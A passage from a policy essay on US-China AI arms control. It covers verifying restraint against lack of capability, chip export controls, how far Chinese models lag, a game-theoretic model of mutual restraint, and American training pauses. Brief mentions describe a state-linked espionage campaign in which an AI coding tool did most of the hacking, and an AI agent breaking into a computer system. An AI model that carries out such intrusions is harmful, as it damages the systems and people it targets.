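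Dodge and Hochberg support this with China's record on trade agreements, and compare its behaviour with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms treaties. They also cite a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, less than four months after China's premier proposed the new organisation. A group working for the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 targets, and the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In a footnote, they say that Claude largely wrote the section containing this example and most of their other recent evidence. The facts in that section are easy enough to check, but they concern spying and trade and don't show what Beijing would do under a limit on AI. China's apparent breach of its 2015 promise on commercial hacking is better evidence for the charge.

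Their second reason proves less than they think. A country that is behind would propose limits if it wanted to trick the leader, but also if it feared losing control of AI or being dominated by whoever won. An offer that both an honest and a dishonest government would make is a cheap signal, so Washington should not take it as proof of good or bad faith.

The first reason is stronger, but it depends on which limit the two sides choose. Each side can gain by cheating when the other cannot see it. Dodge and Hochberg argue that neither side could ever see the other cheating, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. That is a good objection to a limit on what models do in private, but a weaker one to a limit on releasing models or building very large data centres, because each side can see much of that activity for itself. Even the Soviet Union, whose record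 Dodge and Hochberg call extremely poor, seems to have kept to the SALT II ceilings that were easiest to count.

MacCarthy and Schonander want talks without a bargain, which indirectly addresses the fear of being cheated in the talks. If neither side gives anything up in return for a promise, neither gains by making a false one. This does not address the case against arms control itself, and they also think arms control is premature.

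Acting on the charge would also increase Chinese distrust. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, software and talent as broadly as it can, and to go as fast as possible. Chinese officials already suspect that American talk of safety is a way to keep their country behind, and this policy would give them good reason to think so. Each government would then dismiss the other's proposals on the same grounds.

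Beijing could answer the charge by taking steps that a cheat would be reluctant to take. It could hold back an open-weight model on safety grounds and lose the users it would have gained. It could let foreign experts test its best models before release, or declare the smuggled chips in its data centres. Xi's calls for human control have not come with any public offer of this kind. Washington could ask for one, but it would have to be ready for Beijing to ask what it would get in return.

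## Telling restraint from lack of capability

At the end of 2025, the strongest Chinese models had been trained with far less computing power than the strongest American ones. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, against roughly 7 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, although it labels both American figures speculative. If Beijing had promised then to train nothing above 10²⁶ operations, its laboratories would probably already have been complying, and outsiders could not have told whether China was holding back or was short of chips.

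A model's size alone is weak evidence of whether its developer held back or could not build a larger one. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that took only slightly more computing to train than Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI could do more, since it released GPT-5 two days later.

### Four reasons for doing less

A state may do less than its rival for at least four reasons.

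- Inability: it lacks the money, skill or equipment, as the Soviet Union may have done with its unreliable satellite interceptors.
- Imposed inability: it would have the means if another state did not withhold them.
- Prudent choice: it has the means but does better without the capability, whatever its rival does.
- Conditional restraint: it has the means and would gain by using them, but holds back as long as its rival does.

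Restraint can form part of a tacit bargain only if it is conditional. Being denied a capability by another state also differs from simply lagging behind, because the other state can quickly end the denial by granting a licence, and the denied state can blame it for the lack.

Four kinds of evidence help to tell these reasons apart.

1. Unused capacity. If a state leaves chips, factories or trained people idle, it isn't simply unable.
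2. Options visibly forgone. A state may develop something and not deploy it, or turn down something that a supplier offers.
3. Behaviour when the limit loosens. If a supplier lifts a ban and the state buys all it can, the ban was holding it back.
4. Timing. A state whose restraint depends on its rival should slow down when the rival does and speed up when the rival does. Prudent choice would not produce that pattern.

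### China's small nuclear arsenal

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964 and promised the same day never to use one first. The United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of warheads, while outside estimates of the Chinese stockpile stayed in the low hundreds for decades.

Some scholars attribute China's small nuclear arsenal to doctrine. The political scientists Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros argued in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010) that Chinese leaders thought a few surviving warheads were enough to deter an attack, and continued to think so after the country grew richer. They also cited political turmoil and weak military planning. Other scholars emphasise limited money and technology. China was poor, the Cultural Revolution disrupted its weapons programmes, and it fielded its first solid-fuelled intercontinental missile only in the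 mid-2000s.

By these tests, inability explains most of China's nuclear conduct in the 1960s and 1970s, when it had little spare capacity. The evidence of deliberate restraint is stronger from the 1980s on. China tested a neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation, and apparently never deployed it. It stopped making plutonium for weapons around 1990, when by outside estimates it had enough for perhaps twice as many warheads as it owned. Its arsenal then hardly grew while its economy expanded several times over.

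China's nuclear stockpile then grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024, by the Pentagon's estimates, and in 2021 researchers found about 300 new missile silos in commercial satellite images. Beijing probably changed its mind about how many warheads it wanted, perhaps because of American missile defences or because Xi Jinping wants forces that match his country's rank. Sceptics can say that it had always wanted a large arsenal and was waiting until it could build one, but it would have had to keep waiting for some twenty years after it could afford more warheads.

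The size of China's nuclear arsenal did not follow anyone else's. It stayed small while the superpowers raced, did not shrink when they cut theirs, and grew when the American arsenal was roughly level. This pattern indicates a prudent choice, and an observer in 2005 would have been right to infer one but wrong to expect it to last. Washington had benefited from the small arsenal for decades without giving anything in return, so it had no promise to cite when China changed course.

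### Chips that Beijing does not want

American export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that Washington has tightened them repeatedly, and in April 2025 banned even the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. These controls are a clear case of imposed inability. The H200, a stronger Nvidia chip, is a more interesting case because Washington later lifted its ban.

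The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, provided American buyers had enough and the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent got clearance for more than 400,000, according to a Reuters report cited in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. If American controls had been the only limit, the chips should have arrived in large numbers.

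Beijing kept most of the H200s out of the mainland. In July it planned to let companies buy some, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they explained how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The first deliveries came in August, but each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By the autumn, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, while several big internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

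An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so the Hong Kong stockpile equals more than a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power in China. That is a large amount of unused capacity, and Beijing has very visibly passed it up. By those two tests alone, China appears to be holding back on AI.

China's limits on H200 purchases are almost certainly not an attempt to restrain AI development. Beijing's reported concerns are dependence on American technology, the health of its own chip industry and cybersecurity. It wanted companies to run models on Chinese processors and keep the H200s for training, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to slow training. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that the July easing was meant to relieve a training bottleneck for a time, with self-sufficiency still the goal. The limits are a prudent choice about suppliers,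 though they put China's AI companies at a disadvantage.

Chinese AI companies behave as if they were short of chips. CNA reports that at the end of October an unofficial seller was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. It also cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that export rules permit, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

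Chinese developers say the same, and they do not cite caution as a reason for training smaller models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The prices and orders support his account, though a developer that has fallen behind has a motive to blame a shortage.

Domestic chips may eventually make it easier to tell restraint from lack of capability. Chinese processors still can't match everything the H200 does, though James describes them as having cornered the home market, presumably helped by Beijing's import limits. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. If Chinese factories one day made enough chips for the country's laboratories, and the laboratories still trained small models, the evidence of restraint would be much stronger than it is now.

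### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models trail American ones by several months, but the figure depends on who measures it and how. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, measured the lag of one leading Chinese model in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). DeepSeek's own paper gave a smaller figure, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a later comparison by Epoch AI.

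| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight and best closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, on CAISI's tests | about 8 months | NIST |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, by DeepSeek's account | 3 to 6 months | Council on Foreign Relations |
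| GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months | Tom's Hardware |

The four-month figure isn't strictly a measure of China, because other countries also publish open-weight models. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some non-public ones, which makes its figure harder to skew in a model's favor.

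Even with the same tests, the lag depends on how it is defined. Suppose a Chinese model released in September scores 148, and American models scored 146 in January and 150 in May. The lag is four months if measured from the May model and eight if measured from the January model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's results, which would give a lag of about six months here. The gap can look very small when measured in scores instead of months. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart, according to Caixin Global (2026).

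These figures don't establish a motive, because a follower racing with too few chips could trail by seven months, and so could one that had decided never to lead. But the lag is surprisingly small given how much the two countries' training runs differed in size. American agencies think one reason is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers and can pass on skills with far fewer resources than it took to develop them. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

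Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they rely on copying American models. If the accusation is right, it would be strong evidence against restraint, because a developer copies a capability when it wants it but lacks the resources to build it. The Chinese lag would also depend partly on how well American companies guard their models. Tom's Hardware suggests that better defences, together with tighter chip rules, could stretch the lag to nine months.

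The gap between Chinese and American models is unusually wide in hacking. The British and American testing institutes examined Kimi K3 in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On one of their benchmarks, which measures whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Yet the same model ranked third in the world on a general index that month.

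Moonshot might have deliberately left out training in cyberattacks. It might equally have lacked the data or computing power, or copied a model that refused to answer questions about them. If it did hold back, it missed a chance to show it. A laboratory can't get credit for restraint from a low score alone, but it would if it published which capabilities it had decided not to train and let outsiders check.

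### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies had got around the chip controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department's new rule, described in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), is meant to stop this. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless an American company will use them.

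Twelve million units equal about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Running at half their peak speed, 750 H100s would train a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking in a little over four months, but would need more than eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Washington has in effect capped Chinese training runs on rented computing without seeking Beijing's agreement.

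This tightening tests whether Chinese laboratories have been holding back by choice, because if they have, losing rented chips should not slow them much. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has already postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. The report is unconfirmed and covers only one company, but it suggests a shortage. There should be more evidence after the 90 days run out in mid-February 2027.

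Chinese conduct on AI does not seem to have determined the rule's timing either. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy on President Biden's National Security Council, attributed the timing to the controversy around Jensen Huang in a post on X reported by VOA. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Chinese officials would therefore have very little evidence of what conduct would earn a looser rule.

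### What controls do to a tacit bargain

When China doesn't build something, Washington can attribute that to the chips China can't buy, so even real Chinese restraint would look like weakness.

The leading side also has less reason to offer anything. In the repeated game described earlier, mutual restraint was worth 2.5 a round to each side, racing alone 3.2 and a mutual race 1.0. Call the American payoff from a mutual race P, and suppose that chip controls raise it, because China races badly. Restraint then holds for the United States only if its discount factor satisfies

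δ ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − P).

Sustaining mutual restraint requires a discount factor of about 0.32 at P = 1.0, 0.58 at P = 2.0 and 0.88 at P = 2.4. Once P reaches 2.5, no discount factor is high enough, because the United States does as well by racing against a rival held back by controls as it does when both stop. Effective controls could therefore move Washington from a prisoner's dilemma into Deadlock without changing its view of Beijing.

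Beijing sees the controls as hostile. On 17 November the Chinese commerce ministry said that the new rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reported that the foreign ministry's spokesman called the rule economic coercion. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay argues that such controls block any shared safety regime and could tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

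Resentment of the controls has not stopped China from talking, though. Two days after the threat, Beijing asked for coordination on AI safety in its account of the Shenzhen summit and did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But that resentment may still have kept China from believing that Washington would ever accept a limit on itself.

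### The case that controls buy time

Defenders of the controls draw the opposite conclusion. Dario Amodei argued in September that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since Chinese projects that did not slow down would otherwise overtake them. He wanted the democracies to widen that lead as far as they could to give themselves room to slow down. With a seven-month lead, the United States could pause for six months and still be ahead, but if it led by only one month, a pause would risk losing the lead.

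In Gan's model of a pause, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up so fast that the two could not begin an agreement at all. A gap in chips gives the leader time to notice a breakout and respond, which makes a pause less frightening for the side with more to lose.

China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written after Anthropic announced Mythos, proposes using the lead in this way. It recommends that when a model crosses a defined threshold, its developer give others time to repair their defences, and that Beijing promise to do the same if it ever leads. Washington could offer selected Chinese companies closely supervised use of Mythos to find flaws in their own software. The essay accepts that China will see tighter chip controls as a breach of the earlier truce. It also says that serious talks on control are probably not possible until China has comparable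 models, although its plan depends on acting before then.

Nobody has said how much lead time is enough. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington, and none of them had a clear answer. She thinks the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better, because the fear of losing to China does not depend much on benchmarks. Politicians kept warning that China was catching up even after CAISI measured a US lead of eight months. American officials can therefore believe that China is too far behind for the US to need to make a concession, while also believing it is too close for the US to risk one.

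The argument would be easier to believe if someone tied it to a number. Washington could say, for example, that when CAISI's measure showed a nine-month lead, it would hold its companies to a three-month pause on larger training runs. The public could check that commitment, and it would give Beijing a reason to see the controls as something other than a plan to stay ahead forever. The drawback is that China would lose the pause if it narrowed the lead.

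### American pauses look different from Beijing

The same tests apply to the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic had the chips to continue when they paused some training after the July break-in at Hugging Face, so they did not pause for lack of capability. The pauses followed the companies' own accidents. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July and Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 in August do not seem to have affected when the companies stopped or restarted. The companies paused out of prudence, which gives Beijing little reason to do the same.

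American power shortages could mislead Beijing, as the Hong Kong stockpile could mislead Washington. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked buildings with electricity ready for them. A Chinese analyst who compared the number of American chips with American training runs might conclude that the Americans were choosing to leave capacity unused, when they were waiting for electricity and would use the chips as soon as they could.

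If Washington wanted a pause to count as restraint, it would have to begin one when developers had enough electricity, their safeguards worked and no AI agent had recently broken into a computer system. It would also have to say what Chinese conduct would end the pause.
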